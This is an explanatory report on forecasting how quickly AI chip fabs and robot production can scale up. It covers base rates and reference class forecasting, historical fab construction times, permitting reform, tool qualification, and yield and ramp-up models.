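# Forecasting how fast AI chip and robot manufacturing can scale up

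## What is being forecast, and how base rates are used

Forecasting how fast AI chip and robot manufacturing can scale up means estimating how long a company or country needs to go from making few of these goods to making many. AI chips are the processors that train and run AI models, and factories called fabs make them on silicon wafers. The robots range from factory arms to humanoids, which have roughly human limbs and proportions. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research institute Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) point out that software spreads almost instantly once it exists, while every robot has to be built from physical parts in a factory. Chips also have to be physically manufactured.

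Such estimates rely mainly on base rates, which describe how often, how fast or how late things happened in a set of similar past cases. Forecasters call that set a reference class.

### Which date?

In practice the question usually arrives in the same form. A company announces a chip or robot factory and attaches a date, and a forecaster has to say when the factory will produce in quantity. Before any history comes in there is a snag, because a factory has at least seven dates and announcements tend to blur them:

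- **Announcement:** the company makes the plan public, sometimes before it has a site or the money.
- **Groundbreaking:** construction starts.
- **Building complete:** the structure is ready for equipment.
- **Tool move-in:** installation of the production machines begins.
- **First output:** a test chip or a trial robot comes off the line.
- **Volume production:** customers receive steady output, usually well below full capacity at first.
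- **Full capacity:** the plant reaches its planned rate. The climb from first output to this point is the ramp.

Tesla and SpaceX plan to build a chip factory called Terafab in Texas. According to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite* (2026), the first test chip is due around the second quarter of 2027 from a research fab in Austin, and volume production is due in late 2028 at a different site. Two forecasters who expect this same schedule may therefore answer "2027" and "2028" because one is forecasting the first test chip and the other is forecasting volume production.

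The gap between starting production and reaching the target rate can be just as wide. Denain and Rivière put the output of RoboFab, the robot maker Agility's factory, at 150 to 500 humanoids a year, which is 5 percent or less of its stated target of 10,000. Tesla's figure of about 20,000 Optimus humanoids a week is also a target rate for a line that has only begun early production, and UNN's *Musk announced the timeline for the release of Terafab chips* (2026) places it a year or more away. Some claims give a time horizon but none of the seven dates. For example, Data Centre Magazine's *OpenAI Strategy Moves to Reshore Data Centre Supply Chains* describes a ten-year OpenAI plan to bring hardware manufacturing back to the United States.

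Build times also need the same starting point to be comparable. If historical build times are measured from groundbreaking but the company measures from its press release, the comparison is off by the time between the two.

### The planning fallacy

A company's own date can be too early, and studying its plan closely may not correct the error. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) distinguishes singular information, which describes the case at hand (this site, this contractor, this order of machines), from distributional information, which describes how similar cases turned out. People rely heavily on singular information, even when they have little of it, and neglect distributional information. This leads to the planning fallacy, in which people underestimate how long a project will take despite ample experience of past delays, and sometimes even when the underestimate harms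 them.

Projects run late partly because many things have to go right. A building opens on time only if the materials arrive, workers don't strike and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but if ten independent mishaps each have a 5 percent chance, for example, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. Planners who sense this add a margin, but it is usually too small because they anchor on the original date.

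Kahneman and Tversky called the detailed approach internal and the statistical one external, but they are now known as the inside view and the outside view. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg 2006) retells an example from Kahneman's own experience. He was on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel, and its members privately guessed that they needed another 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had fared from the same stage. He recalled that about 40 percent had given up and that none of the rest had finished in under seven years. The team carried on anyway and took eight years to finish.

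The 40 percent matters as much as the eight years. Forecasters can use a reference class containing only finished factories to estimate how long a factory takes if it gets finished, but not the chance that it never does.

Buehler et al. (1994), who ran experiments on time estimates, describe people who make an optimistic prediction for their next task even though they believe their predictions are usually unrealistic. Flyvbjerg distinguishes this kind of optimism bias, which is honest self-deception, from strategic misrepresentation, in which promoters deliberately distort the numbers to win approval or funds. His example is cities that compete for rail money, but companies also have a reason to announce early factory dates, which can help them attract investors and subsidies. The outside view addresses both problems by starting from the outcomes of past projects instead of from promises.

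### From a class to a forecast

Reference class forecasting is a procedure for taking the outside view. Flyvbjerg developed the first practical version with the consultancy Cowi for the UK Department for Transport, and his road figures illustrate the steps.

The forecaster first chooses a reference class, which has to be broad enough to yield statistics and narrow enough that its members resemble the new case. For roads, the class contained 172 completed projects.

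The second step is to use the whole distribution of outcomes, not only its average. Forty percent of the road projects overran their budgets by no more than 10 percent, and 80 percent by no more than 32 percent.

The third step is to place the new case in that distribution. For a road estimated to cost £100 million, a planner should budget £132 million to accept a one-in-five risk of overrun, or £115 million to accept even odds. A forecast of a date works the same way, with one date the project has an even chance of meeting and a later one it will probably meet.

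The fourth step is to adjust for what is special about the case, and here Kahneman and Tversky supply a formula. Let A be the class average, G the forecaster's guess from the details, and ρ the correlation between such guesses and actual outcomes. Then

forecast = A + ρ × (G − A)

In their example, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when books of its type average 4,000. He thinks he could pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80 percent of the time, so ρ is roughly 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800. If his guesses were no better than chance, ρ would be zero and the forecast would be the class average.

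The formula needs adjusting for factories because it assumes that guesses are right on average, and company dates are not. Suppose (the figures are invented) that fabs in the class took 40 months on average, that a company promises 24, and that ρ is 0.3. The unadjusted formula gives 40 − 0.3 × 16, or about 35 months. But if firms in the class typically promised 26 months and took 40, a promise of 24 is weak evidence of speed, because it is only 2 months better than the usual promise. If promises and outcomes have similar spreads, the forecast should be 40 − 0.3 × 2, or about 39 months.

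The range of a forecast needs correcting as well as the central guess. Kahneman and Tversky report that when people state a range they are 98 percent sure of, the truth typically falls outside it more than a quarter of the time. Under standard assumptions, the range for a single case should be √(1 − ρ²) times as wide as the range for its class, where ρ is the correlation between predictions and outcomes. If ρ is 0.4, which reflects quite useful knowledge of a project, the range should be about 92 percent as wide, a reduction of only 8 percent.

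Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged that their procedure had not been systematically evaluated. Flyvbjerg cites experiments in which prompting people to consider outside information made their forecasts more realistic. In one, new students expected on average to outperform 84 percent of their peers, while a second group, who first answered questions about their own and their peers' entrance scores, gave ratings 20 percent lower. That task is very different from forecasting for a chip fab. A better argument for the method is the poor record of forecasts made without it. Average cost overruns in Flyvbjerg's transport data were 44.7 percent for rail, 33.8 percent for bridges and tunnels and 20.4 percent for roads, with no improvement over 70 years. Bad data or crude models would produce errors in both directions, but these forecasts tended to underestimate costs.

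### Which class?

The first step, choosing a reference class, is the hardest because a project belongs to many classes at once. Kahneman and Tversky used the example of a book, whose relevant class might be the same author's books, books on the same topic, or hardcover novels in general. They noted that the closest class is often too small, while the largest is too mixed.

Flyvbjerg and his colleagues have since extended the cost data to 25 types of project. The rows below come from *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024* (2024).

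| Project type | Projects | Mean cost overrun | On or under budget | More than 50% over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 3% | 55% |
| IT | 5,403 | 73% | 59% | 18% |
| Building | 310 | 52% | 29% | 25% |
| Steel mill | 19 | 19% | 11% | 5% |
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 61% | 0% |

The table has no row for chip fabs, so a forecaster has to choose among the others. A fab is a building, it houses heavy process equipment as a steel mill does, and its complexity might justify a comparison with nuclear power. A $20 billion budget becomes about $24 billion with the average overrun for steel mills, $30 billion with the average for buildings and $44 billion with the average for nuclear power. Most IT projects kept to their budgets, but a minority went so far over that the mean overrun is still 73 percent. Quoting only the mean would therefore misdescribe the typical project, but leaving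 it out would hide the risk of a very large overrun.

These figures also measure cost overruns, while the question here is about time, and the two can differ a good deal within one class of project. For hydroelectric dams, the *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019) gives mean overruns of 96 percent for cost and 42 percent for schedule, with medians of 32 and 27 percent. Applied to a 36-month plan, the schedule figures suggest about 46 months at the median and 51 at the mean. Flyvbjerg and Gardner report in *How Big Things Get Done* that nearly 48 percent of big projects of all kinds finish on budget, but only 8.5 percent finish both on budget and on time.

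Forecasters have long complained that people pick the reference class that suits them. An enthusiast for a new Texas fab can cite Tesla's Shanghai car plant, which went from groundbreaking to trial production in 8 months by Denain and Rivière's account, while a sceptic can cite cutting-edge American chip factories, which can take three years or more to build, according to The Standard's *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab targets 2028 for volume chip production, Musk says*. Both will say they are using base rates. Read the Sequences, the online edition of Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning, recommends asking how long similar projects took while ignoring everything special about the new one. That is good advice for guarding against wishful thinking, but it doesn't settle this dispute, because someone still has to decide which projects count as similar, and that decision depends on the new project's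 special features.

Data can help somewhat in choosing which projects to compare. The Department for Transport pooled types of project only where statistical tests and other analyses showed a similar risk of overrun. Forecasters can also predict the percentage by which a project will overrun its schedule instead of its length in months. Kahneman and Tversky suggest this for novel products, because people plan unrealistically in the same ways on very different projects. It works only if the schedules come from the same stage of each project. The British uplifts apply to budgets at the decision to build, and when consultants used them on an Edinburgh tram line at an earlier stage, they warned that the result was probably too low. Forecasts based on a date from a press release need the same caution.

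Choosing a reference class still involves judgement, so the best response is to use several classes and state the weight given to each. Planners of fusion power plants already combine classes because no fleet of fusion plants exists. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) describes how Britain's STEP programme draws on nuclear fission, large scientific facilities, space missions and transport.

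Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10 percent of recent American fabs reached volume production within 30 months of groundbreaking, as did 70 percent of the same company's earlier factories and 30 percent of large industrial projects generally. Weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 give a probability of 0.06 + 0.14 + 0.06, or 26 percent. A reader who trusts the company's record more, and uses weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, gets 44 percent. Because the weights are stated, both readers can see that they disagree about how much each group should count. A forecaster can still abuse the weights, particularly by setting them after seeing the answers.

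The inside view is still useful as a check on base rates. Denain and Rivière used both methods on a scenario in which demand for robots jumps hugely at the end of 2027. Past surges in demand suggested production of 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. Their analysis of factories and parts suggested that 5 to 10 million was plausible and that more than 15 million would take unusual luck.

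### Growth rates and doubling times

That last forecast concerns a whole industry, for which the natural measure is a rate of growth. Some sources give an annual production multiplier, m, which is one year's output divided by the previous year's. Others give a doubling time. At a steady rate, output after t months is the starting output times m^(t/12). Setting that factor equal to 2 and solving for t gives

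doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln(m)

Denain and Rivière estimate that American fighter plane production in the Second World War grew 2.8-fold per year after mobilisation. At that rate, production doubles about every 8 months (12 × ln 2 / ln 2.8) and increases tenfold, which is 3.3 doublings, in about 27 months.

Multipliers and doubling times do not move in proportion. Before mobilisation the fighter multiplier was 1.25, which means a doubling every 37 months. During mobilisation the multiplier rose by a factor of 2.2 and the doubling time shrank by a factor of 4.6, so the same surge can look modest or spectacular depending on which figure a writer reports. The formula assumes smooth growth, which suits an industry with many plants better than a single new factory, whose output stays at zero for years and then jumps.

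## How long it takes to build a chip factory

Before a new fab can produce chips, its owner must get permits, put up the building and install the machines. Published estimates of how long this takes range from about a year and a half to five years, mainly because they cover different countries and use different start and end points.

### What a fab needs

A fab is built around a cleanroom, a hall where filters keep the air almost free of dust. A single particle can ruin a chip. Intel's *How a Fab is Built* (2023) describes a building 70 feet tall with four levels, three of which support the cleanroom level. The building contains about 1,200 production machines, called tools, and 1,500 pieces of utility equipment.

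Much of the work of building a chip factory, or fab, goes into power, piping and air handling. In 2023 the construction company Exyte won a contract for a fab in eastern Germany with a 40,000 square metre utilities building and a cleanroom of only 22,000 square metres, according to its *Delivering complex fabs with speed and precision*. Exyte executive Herbert Blaschitz said in a 2025 conference talk, reported by the trade magazine Semiconductor Digest, that a very large fab can have 2,000 tools with about 50 utility and process connections each, or about 100,000 connections in total.

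*No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists seven requirements for a fab site: a large plot, stable ground, water, electricity, skilled workers, transport links and nearby land for suppliers. Samsung's fab in Austin, Texas, occupies 640 acres. A modern fab uses around five million gallons of water a day, and an advanced one can use as much electricity in a year as 50,000 homes. The power supply also has to be steady. When the Texas grid failed in February 2021, Samsung, NXP and Infineon fabs shut down for several weeks, which cost Samsung alone more than $270 million.

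Suppliers of rare gases and specialty chemicals need to be near fabs because fabs use so much of both. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips for other firms, announced a fab in Arizona, and several of its Taiwanese suppliers then said they would open plants nearby.

Vibration limits where and how companies can build fabs. Movement too slight for a person to feel can disturb the tools, so companies avoid land near highways, airports and railways. According to STRUCTURE magazine's *Structural Engineering's Importance in Semiconductor Fab Design*, engineers also stiffen the frame, keep heavy utility equipment away from the cleanroom, hang pipes on springs and stand the tools on special bases. Japan and Taiwan build fabs quickly despite frequent earthquakes, so good engineering can partly make up for unstable ground.

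Governments can prepare some of this in advance. Singapore has four industrial estates where plots already have power and roads, and some ready-made buildings have chilled water, gas supply and vibration control. A company that starts on bare land has to arrange all of that itself, so two fabs that break ground on the same day may be at very different stages.

### From permit to finished building

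Design and permits come first. An American fab may need an air permit under the Clean Air Act, permission from the Army Corps of Engineers to fill wetlands or streams, state approvals, and local zoning and building permits. Agencies can review some of these at the same time, as the Army Corps, the Texas environmental commission and the city did when Samsung applied to expand its Austin fab in 2014. According to a 2017 White House report cited by VerWey, air permits were the main barrier to timely permitting and took 12 to 18 months for some large projects.

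TSMC builds in three stages, according to its letter to Maricopa County, Arizona, which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2025) attached to its own reply. The company starts with the core and shell, meaning the foundation, steel frame and outer walls. Contractors then install the cleanroom, the mechanical and electrical systems, and the process piping. In the last stage, tool hookup, they run pipes and wiring to the places where the tools will stand. Tool installation can begin only after that.

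Intel's 2023 fact sheet gives three to four years as the time to complete a fab, and its *How a Semiconductor Factory Works* gives three to five. Neither defines when that period starts or ends. Blaschitz put the construction work at 30 to 40 million hours, with 83,000 tons of steel reinforcement and 785,000 cubic yards of concrete.

### The record of 635 fabs

VerWey used World Fab Forecast, a database kept by the industry association SEMI, to study about 635 greenfield fabs (those built on empty sites) that started construction from 1990 onwards and reached production by 1 December 2020. The mean time from the start of construction to the start of production was 682 days, or about 22 months.

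The table gives his regional means and separate means for the largest fabs, those with a capacity of at least 100,000 wafer starts per month. Wafer starts per month are the usual measure of how many silicon wafers a fab can process.

| Region | All greenfield fabs (days) | Largest fabs only (days) | Number of largest fabs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 584 | 666 | 7 |
| South Korea | 620 | 664 | 7 |
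| Taiwan | 654 | 731 | 4 |
| Europe and Middle East | 690 | – | – |
| China | 701 | 655 | 32 |
| Americas | 736 | – | – |
| Southeast Asia | 781 | 720 | 4 |

Recent American fabs took longer to build than the 30-year average for the Americas suggests. In the United States, mean construction time rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 days, or 30 months, in the 2010s, while the number of new fabs fell from 55 to 22. China built 14 fabs in the 1990s and 95 in the 2010s, and its mean fell from 747 days in the 2000s to 675 in the 2010s. Taiwan built 27 fabs in each of the 1990s and 2010s, and its mean rose only from 610 to 642 days.

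VerWey blames slow American construction partly on permitting, but his data are weak evidence for that. He measures from the start of construction, when a company normally has its main permits, so the extra 253 days could include permit disputes during construction but not the wait for permission to begin. Greater complexity is another possible cause, although Taiwan's fabs also became more complex and took only a month longer. Loss of practice fits the figures better, because the country that built fewer fabs slowed down and the country that built many more sped up. But three countries are too few to settle the matter, especially as they were building different kinds of fab.

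### What the averages leave out

VerWey notes that his count excludes permits and design, so the full wait is longer than 682 days. He also leaves out expansions of existing sites, which TSMC and Samsung often build. Expansions may well be quicker, since the owner already has land, power and a workforce there.

Cancelled and stalled fabs are missing because they have no production date, so the averages can't show how often an announced fab never opens.

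The December 2020 cut-off also biases the sample. A fab that broke ground on 1 January 2019 could enter it only by reaching production within 700 days. The sample leaves out slower projects from the same year, so the averages for the 2010s are probably too low. This may also explain some of China's improvement, if many of its 95 fabs started late in the decade.

Fabs that open very late raise the average once they open. Texas Instruments began building its RFAB factory in 2004 and finished construction in 2006, but the factory didn't produce its first wafer until 2010, according to R&D World. If 21 fabs averaged 860 days, adding one that took six years (about 2,190 days), as RFAB did, would raise the mean to about 920. VerWey reports means without medians or ranges, so readers can't tell whether most American fabs of the 2010s took about 918 days or a few very late ones raised the mean. They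 also can't find the time within which four in five fabs opened, which a forecaster would want for a cautious estimate.

Fab size also affects construction time. Among the largest fabs, China is the fastest of the five regions with data and Taiwan the slowest, though four Taiwanese fabs are too few to prove that Taiwan builds large fabs slowly. The gap between the fastest and slowest regions narrows from 197 days to 76 when only the largest fabs are compared, so some of the difference between regions evidently comes from what they were building. The United States built no greenfield fab of that size during the period, so these data contain no direct precedent for forecasting a very large American fab.

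More recent records exist, but no one seems to have published updated averages. SEMI's *Historical World Fab Report* (2026) covers more than 1,800 production lines between 2012 and 2023 and lists when fabs started construction and operation. A single-user copy costs $15,400 for non-members, and SEMI's public description gives no build times. An OECD paper that uses SEMI data from 2025 covers where fabs are, what they can make and how much.

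Free trackers of new fabs mostly list plans. Z2Data's *9 Key Statistics on New Semiconductor Fabs Being Built Around the World* covers fabs begun between 2019 and 2025, but warns that their completion dates are early estimates. SEMI (2025) expected 18 fabs to start construction that year and most to begin operating in 2026 or 2027. Base rates calculated from such dates would reflect companies' plans rather than actual build times. Until someone analyses the newer records, 918 days remains the best public figure for an American greenfield fab, even though it covers the 2010s.

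### Why Exyte's comparison looks worse

Exyte has worked on close to 300 fabs in 30 years, and its figures show a much wider gap between countries. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* gives the breakdown, in months:

| Region | Permits and design | Construction starts in month | Construction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14–20 | 14 | 24 | 38 |
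| Europe | 10–18 | 10 | 24 | 34 |
| Singapore and Malaysia | 7–15 | 7 | 16 | 23 |
| Taiwan | 6–13 | 6 | 13 | 19 |

Exyte counts from the start of permitting and design, which is 14 months before construction in the United States and six months before in Taiwan. It stops counting when a fab can start making wafers, which seems to be earlier than VerWey's endpoint, the start of production. In Taiwan, Exyte's construction period is 13 months, while VerWey's average for the 2010s was 21. The figures for the United States are 24 and 30 months. Part of the difference is probably time spent getting the tools to work.

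Adding Exyte's 14 months before construction to VerWey's 30 months from the start of construction to production gives a rough total of 44 months for an American fab. The same sum for Taiwan is 6 + 21, or 27 months. An American fab would then take about 1.6 times as long as a Taiwanese one, instead of twice as long. Both totals could be higher, because Exyte assumes that construction begins at the early end of the range for permits and design.

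The sources also differ on Southeast Asia, which is the slowest region in VerWey's data and the second fastest in Exyte's. Exyte's figure covers only Singapore and Malaysia and presumably reflects current practice, while VerWey's is an average for a wider region over 30 years.

VerWey's numbers deserve more weight, because the reports of Blaschitz's talk don't say how many projects his averages cover. His example of Taiwanese speed was a single very large fab that took about 20 months. Exyte also sells design and construction services, and he recommended one remedy, "virtual commissioning", which means testing a digital model of the fab before building it. Exyte's *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction* makes the milder claim that American fabs *can* take twice as long.

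### Labour and cost

In Exyte's table, a chip factory takes 19 months longer to complete in the United States than in Taiwan, with 8 of those months added before construction and 11 during it. The difference in construction time is partly due to working hours, since Taiwanese crews build around the clock and American crews don't, according to Tom's Hardware.

Building a fab faster takes more workers at once, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a fab needs 35 million hours of work, the middle of Blaschitz's range, and each worker puts in 170 hours a month. Finishing in 24 months would take about 8,600 workers on average, not far above Intel's figure of 7,000, and finishing in 13 months would take about 15,800. To meet the faster schedule, a company must either find nearly twice as many people, including electricians and pipefitters whom other builders also want, or reduce the hours of work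 needed.

Experienced crews need fewer hours to build a fab. Blaschitz said that Taiwanese drawings leave out half of what Western ones contain, because the crews build fabs every day and don't need the detail. McKinsey's *Semiconductor fabs* reports that few builders in the United States have the necessary expertise, and attributes this to a gap of more than 20 years in large-scale fab construction. But VerWey counted 22 American fabs built in the 2010s, which is hard to reconcile with such a gap unless most of them were fairly small.

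More workers would not prevent every delay. McKinsey found that mechanical, electrical and plumbing systems often arrived late even when companies had ordered them early and suppliers had confirmed the orders. Better management helps a little. One recent project saved eight weeks by tracking progress and risks centrally and making other management changes. Austin Commercial's *Key Lessons Learned from High-Precision Fab Delivery* (2026) advises owners to bring in their builder earlier. This is plausible, but Austin Commercial is a builder for Samsung and Texas Instruments and would benefit if owners followed the advice.

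Blaschitz also said that construction costs about twice as much in the United States as in Taiwan, while the tools cost about the same. He put the building at $4–6 billion of a budget of more than $20 billion, so the total cost differs by much less. If an American fab costs $20 billion, including $5 billion for the building, a Taiwanese version would cost about $17.5 billion, making the American one about 14 percent more expensive. The gap can be larger for suppliers. One Taiwanese maker of specialty gases told VerWey's sources that a plant would cost it five to six times as much in the United States. A fab can also be ready before such suppliers are.

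### How much time permitting reform could save

The best-known reform since 2021 concerns the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major actions. VerWey cites government data on 1,276 full environmental impact statements, which took 4.5 years on average. Those statements covered projects of all kinds, and building a fab with private money would not usually trigger the requirement for one. But the CHIPS Act of 2022 subsidises American chip factories. According to *Building Chips in America Act* (2023), a summary from the office of Senator Mark Kelly, who sponsored a later exemption, these subsidies would count as major federal actions, so each subsidised project would need a review.

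President Biden signed the exemption into law on 2 October 2024 (The White House, *Bill Signed S. 2228*, 2024). It spared companies a delay that the subsidies would have created, but it did not make building a fab faster than in the 2010s, when there were no federal subsidies on this scale. Forecasters therefore should not subtract 4.5 years, or anything close to it, from the historical averages.

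The exemption covers only some projects, including those that began by the end of 2024 and those whose federal aid consists of loans or loan guarantees, according to The Lobby News' *S. 2228 · 118th Congress · Senate*. A later fab that takes a large federal grant may still need a review. A Sierra Club official objects in Bloomberg Law's *Semiconductor Plant Permit Carveouts Stoke Environmental Worries* (2024) that communities worried about pollution may now have to rely on contracts between chipmakers and the government.

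Fabs still need air permits, and changes to the permit rules could shorten ordinary projects. In September 2025 the EPA agreed that Maricopa County could let TSMC build the core and shell of a fab before getting an air permit, because an empty shell emits nothing. TSMC would bear the risk that the county might later refuse the permit or make it rebuild the structure.

The possible saving has a limit, since the cleanroom and piping must still wait for the permit. Let P be the months until the permit arrives, D the months until the design is far enough along to start the shell, and S the months it takes to build the shell. If the permit arrives after the design is ready, then

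months saved = the smaller of S and (P − D)

In a made-up example where the permit takes 14 months, the design 8 and the shell 9, starting construction before the permit is granted saves 6 months. If the design also takes 14 months, starting early saves nothing. Exyte's figure combines permits and design, so we can't tell from it which of the two usually holds up construction.

The EPA's letter applied only to TSMC's project, but in May 2026 the agency proposed a similar rule for the whole country. States with their own permit programmes may have to change their regulations before builders there can benefit (The National Law Review, *EPA Proposal Aims to Clarify Scope of Construction Activities*, 2026). The rule was still a proposal that autumn (The National Law Review, *What's New in New Source Review?*, 2026). In November the Senate voted 62 to 33 for a broader bill that would set deadlines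 for federal environmental reviews, and sent it to the House (The National Law Review, *Permitting Reform, AI Growth, Grid Reliability, Building Electrification + OSHA*, 2026).

Fabs have to wait for more than permits. Tsai and Li (2024), in *CHIPS Act waives environmental reviews, but power challenges persist*, point to electricity supply as a remaining difficulty. Even if permits and design took the same time in the United States as in Taiwan, Exyte's total for the United States would fall from 38 months to 30, which is still 11 months longer than in Taiwan.

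## From a finished building to full output

A newly finished fab has a cleanroom, pipes and wiring, but it can't make chips until its owner installs the production machines. TSMC finished building its second Arizona fab in 2025 and planned to start installing machines between July and September 2026, at least six months later, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC brings its most advanced chipmaking node to the US yet*. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, expects volume production there in the second half of 2027, as Nenni (2026) reports in *TSMC to Elon Musk*. If both dates hold, volume production will begin 10 to 17 months after installation starts, and full output will come later.

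### Getting the line to work

Before the tools arrive, technicians check that the cleanroom's temperature, pressure and humidity stay stable, a step called environmental qualification. Published schedules rarely list this step separately, but a few weeks is a reasonable estimate.

Next, the manufacturer moves in the chipmaking tools. According to Tom's Hardware, most tools take hours to days to install and tune, but advanced lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns, take much longer. Getting even the first group of tools running takes months, because they must work in sequence.

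Meanwhile, engineers calibrate each tool by running trial wafers through it, measuring the result (the thickness of a film, say) and adjusting the settings until the tool stays within its limits. iFactory's *Semiconductor Fab Greenfield Planning* allows 6 to 12 months for installing and qualifying all the tools. This is a vendor's rule of thumb, but it roughly fits TSMC's plan for Arizona. Hoxie, Solomon and colleagues (1995), who simulated a fab for Motorola, estimated that late tool qualification would cost $34 million a month.

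Test wafers then take months to pass through the line. The Semiconductor Industry Association, in an explanation published by EMSNow, says that processing a wafer can involve up to 1,400 steps and takes about 12 weeks on average, or 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. If a fault shows up only in the finished chip, engineers may have to wait that long again to learn whether their fix worked. The association allows around 24 weeks to perfect a process, which is only enough time for two average passes through the fab.

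Wafers spend most of those weeks waiting. A post on the SemiWiki forum puts the average trip through a fab at 2.5 to 3.5 times as long as a wafer would need if the fab were empty. At three times, a 12-week trip is four weeks of processing and eight of waiting. Queues lengthen steeply as tools approach full use, so even a mature fab can't keep every tool busy all the time. A new fab has few wafers to queue, but it may have only one tool ready for a given step, and if that tool breaks down, every wafer that needs it has to wait. Robinson estimates in *Setup Time, Tool Qualification, and Cycle Time* that qualifying a second tool for a step cuts a wafer's average time per visit to that step by about half.

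Finished wafers go to assembly and final test, which can add four to eight weeks, according to the trade association ECIA. Customers also have to confirm that the chips perform as specified and will last. A common reliability test runs chips at high temperature for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. If chips fail, engineers may have to return to the fab to fix the problem.

Installing the tools, processing the first wafers, assembling the chips and testing their reliability would take about 11 to 20 months if companies did them one after another. They save time by running wafers on the first tools while crews install the rest.

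Customers also need chips designed for the process. In January 2026 Wei said customers take two to three years to learn to design a complex chip on a new process, and another one or two to qualify it and ramp up production, according to 3DTested's *TSMC very nervous about AI bubble concerns despite another record-setting quarter*. They can design the chips while the fab is under construction, but only if the process is developed enough by then.

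### From wafers to good chips

Once wafers are flowing, output depends on three numbers:

good chips = wafers × chips per wafer × yield

Yield is the share of chips that work, and a simple model predicts it from the density of defects. Suppose that defects land at random, with an average of D per square centimetre, and that a single one ruins a chip. A chip of area A then collects A × D defects on average, and the probability that it has none is

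Y = exp(−A·D)

The table applies the model to a 1 cm² phone chip and a large, 8 cm² AI chip. It assumes a fab that processes 10,000 wafers a month. Each wafer has room for about 640 phone chips or 65 AI chips.

| Chip | Defects per cm² | Yield | Good chips per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone chip, 1 cm² | 0.3 | 74% | 4.7 million |
| Phone chip, 1 cm² | 0.1 | 90% | 5.8 million |
| AI chip, 8 cm² | 0.3 | 9% | 59,000 |
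| AI chip, 8 cm² | 0.1 | 45% | 290,000 |

Early in a production ramp, when defects are common, large chips lose a greater share of their output than small ones because each covers more of the wafer and is more likely to contain a defect. Reducing defects by two-thirds raises the output of phone chips by 22 percent and that of AI chips fivefold.

A reported yield therefore means little without the size of the chip. If 90 percent of 1 cm² chips work, there are about 0.105 defects per cm² under the model, and only 43 percent of 8 cm² chips would work at the same defect density. TSMC got a yield of close to 90 percent on a block of test memory made with its future A14 process, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms significant yield and performance improvements in A14 update*. TSMC plans volume production for 2028, so engineers start improving yields long before a ramp. But the memory block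 is far smaller than an AI chip, so the 90 percent figure doesn't apply to AI chips.

Actual yields differ from the model's predictions. Defects tend to cluster, so more chips are free of defects than the formula predicts, especially among large chips. But some chips fail for reasons the formula leaves out, such as a process setting that is slightly wrong across the whole wafer.

Makers also sell partly defective chips. An AI processor contains many copies of the same circuits, so the maker can switch off a faulty section and sell the chip as a less powerful model. If an 8 cm² chip consists of ten equal sections and can still be sold with one switched off, the saleable share rises from 9 to 34 percent at 0.3 defects per cm², and from 45 to 82 percent at 0.1. The gain on a real chip is smaller, because some of its parts have no spare copy. Two yield figures are comparable only if both count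 perfect chips or both count saleable ones.

### Experiments compete with production

Engineers reduce defects by running experiments to find their causes, but the experiments take up tools that could be making chips for sale. Terwiesch and Bohn model this trade-off in *Learning and Process Improvement during Production Ramp-Up*. An experiment costs more during the ramp because the product still sells at a high price, but its result is also worth more because it improves every later wafer. The line's speed involves a similar trade-off, since running it faster produces more wafers but also more defects.

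Suppose a fab with 12 months of sales ahead could make 100 units a month at perfect yield, but its yield is 45 percent. In the first month, it uses a tenth of its wafers for an experiment that raises the yield to 50 percent. The fab loses 4.5 units that month and gains 5 in each of the next 11 months, or 55 in all. The same experiment in month 11 would still use up 4.5 units but gain only 5. Falling prices would reduce the advantage of experimenting early, but only a large fall would remove it. Low output in the first months can therefore be a deliberate choice, and a forecaster who extrapolates from those months may be too pessimistic.

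Better yields are particularly valuable during a ramp. Bohn and Terwiesch point out in *The Economics of Yield-Driven Processes* that measuring only the cost saving can greatly understate the benefit when capacity is short. If customers are waiting, each additional good chip is also an additional sale.

TSMC attributes faster reductions in defects to high volume and a wide variety of products, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density*. But Hatch and Mowery found in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* that yields improve through deliberate work, not as a by-product of volume. Both can be right if higher volume gives engineers more evidence about defects but they still have to use it to improve yields.

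Bohn (1995) argues that the speed of a ramp depends on how fast engineers detect, diagnose and solve problems. Random variation slows them down by hiding the effects of the changes they test. For example, if yields vary by about 5 percentage points from batch to batch, engineers need roughly 50 batches with a change and 50 without it to detect a gain of 2 points. Detecting a gain of 1 point takes four times as many batches.

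### Copying a fab that works

A new fab can avoid some of this learning by copying one that already works. Intel adopted a strict version of this policy, called Copy Exactly, around 1991. Its volume fabs had to use the same recipe and equipment as the fab that developed the process, even when newer machines were available (Terwiesch and Xu, 2004, *The Copy-Exactly Ramp-Up Strategy*).

In Terwiesch and Xu's model, a firm's knowledge of a process grows with the effort it puts into learning and shrinks whenever it changes the recipe:

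change in knowledge = a × learning effort − b × process change

Here *a* measures how easy the process is to learn, and *b* measures how disruptive a change is. More knowledge raises the yield. A new recipe may lower costs in the long run, but it makes some of the engineers' knowledge obsolete, so postponing a change can be worthwhile even if the change is free. Freezing the recipe is most useful when the firm starts with little knowledge, the process is hard to improve and sensitive to small changes, the product has a short life, and demand is rising steeply. Most of these conditions apply to leading AI chips.

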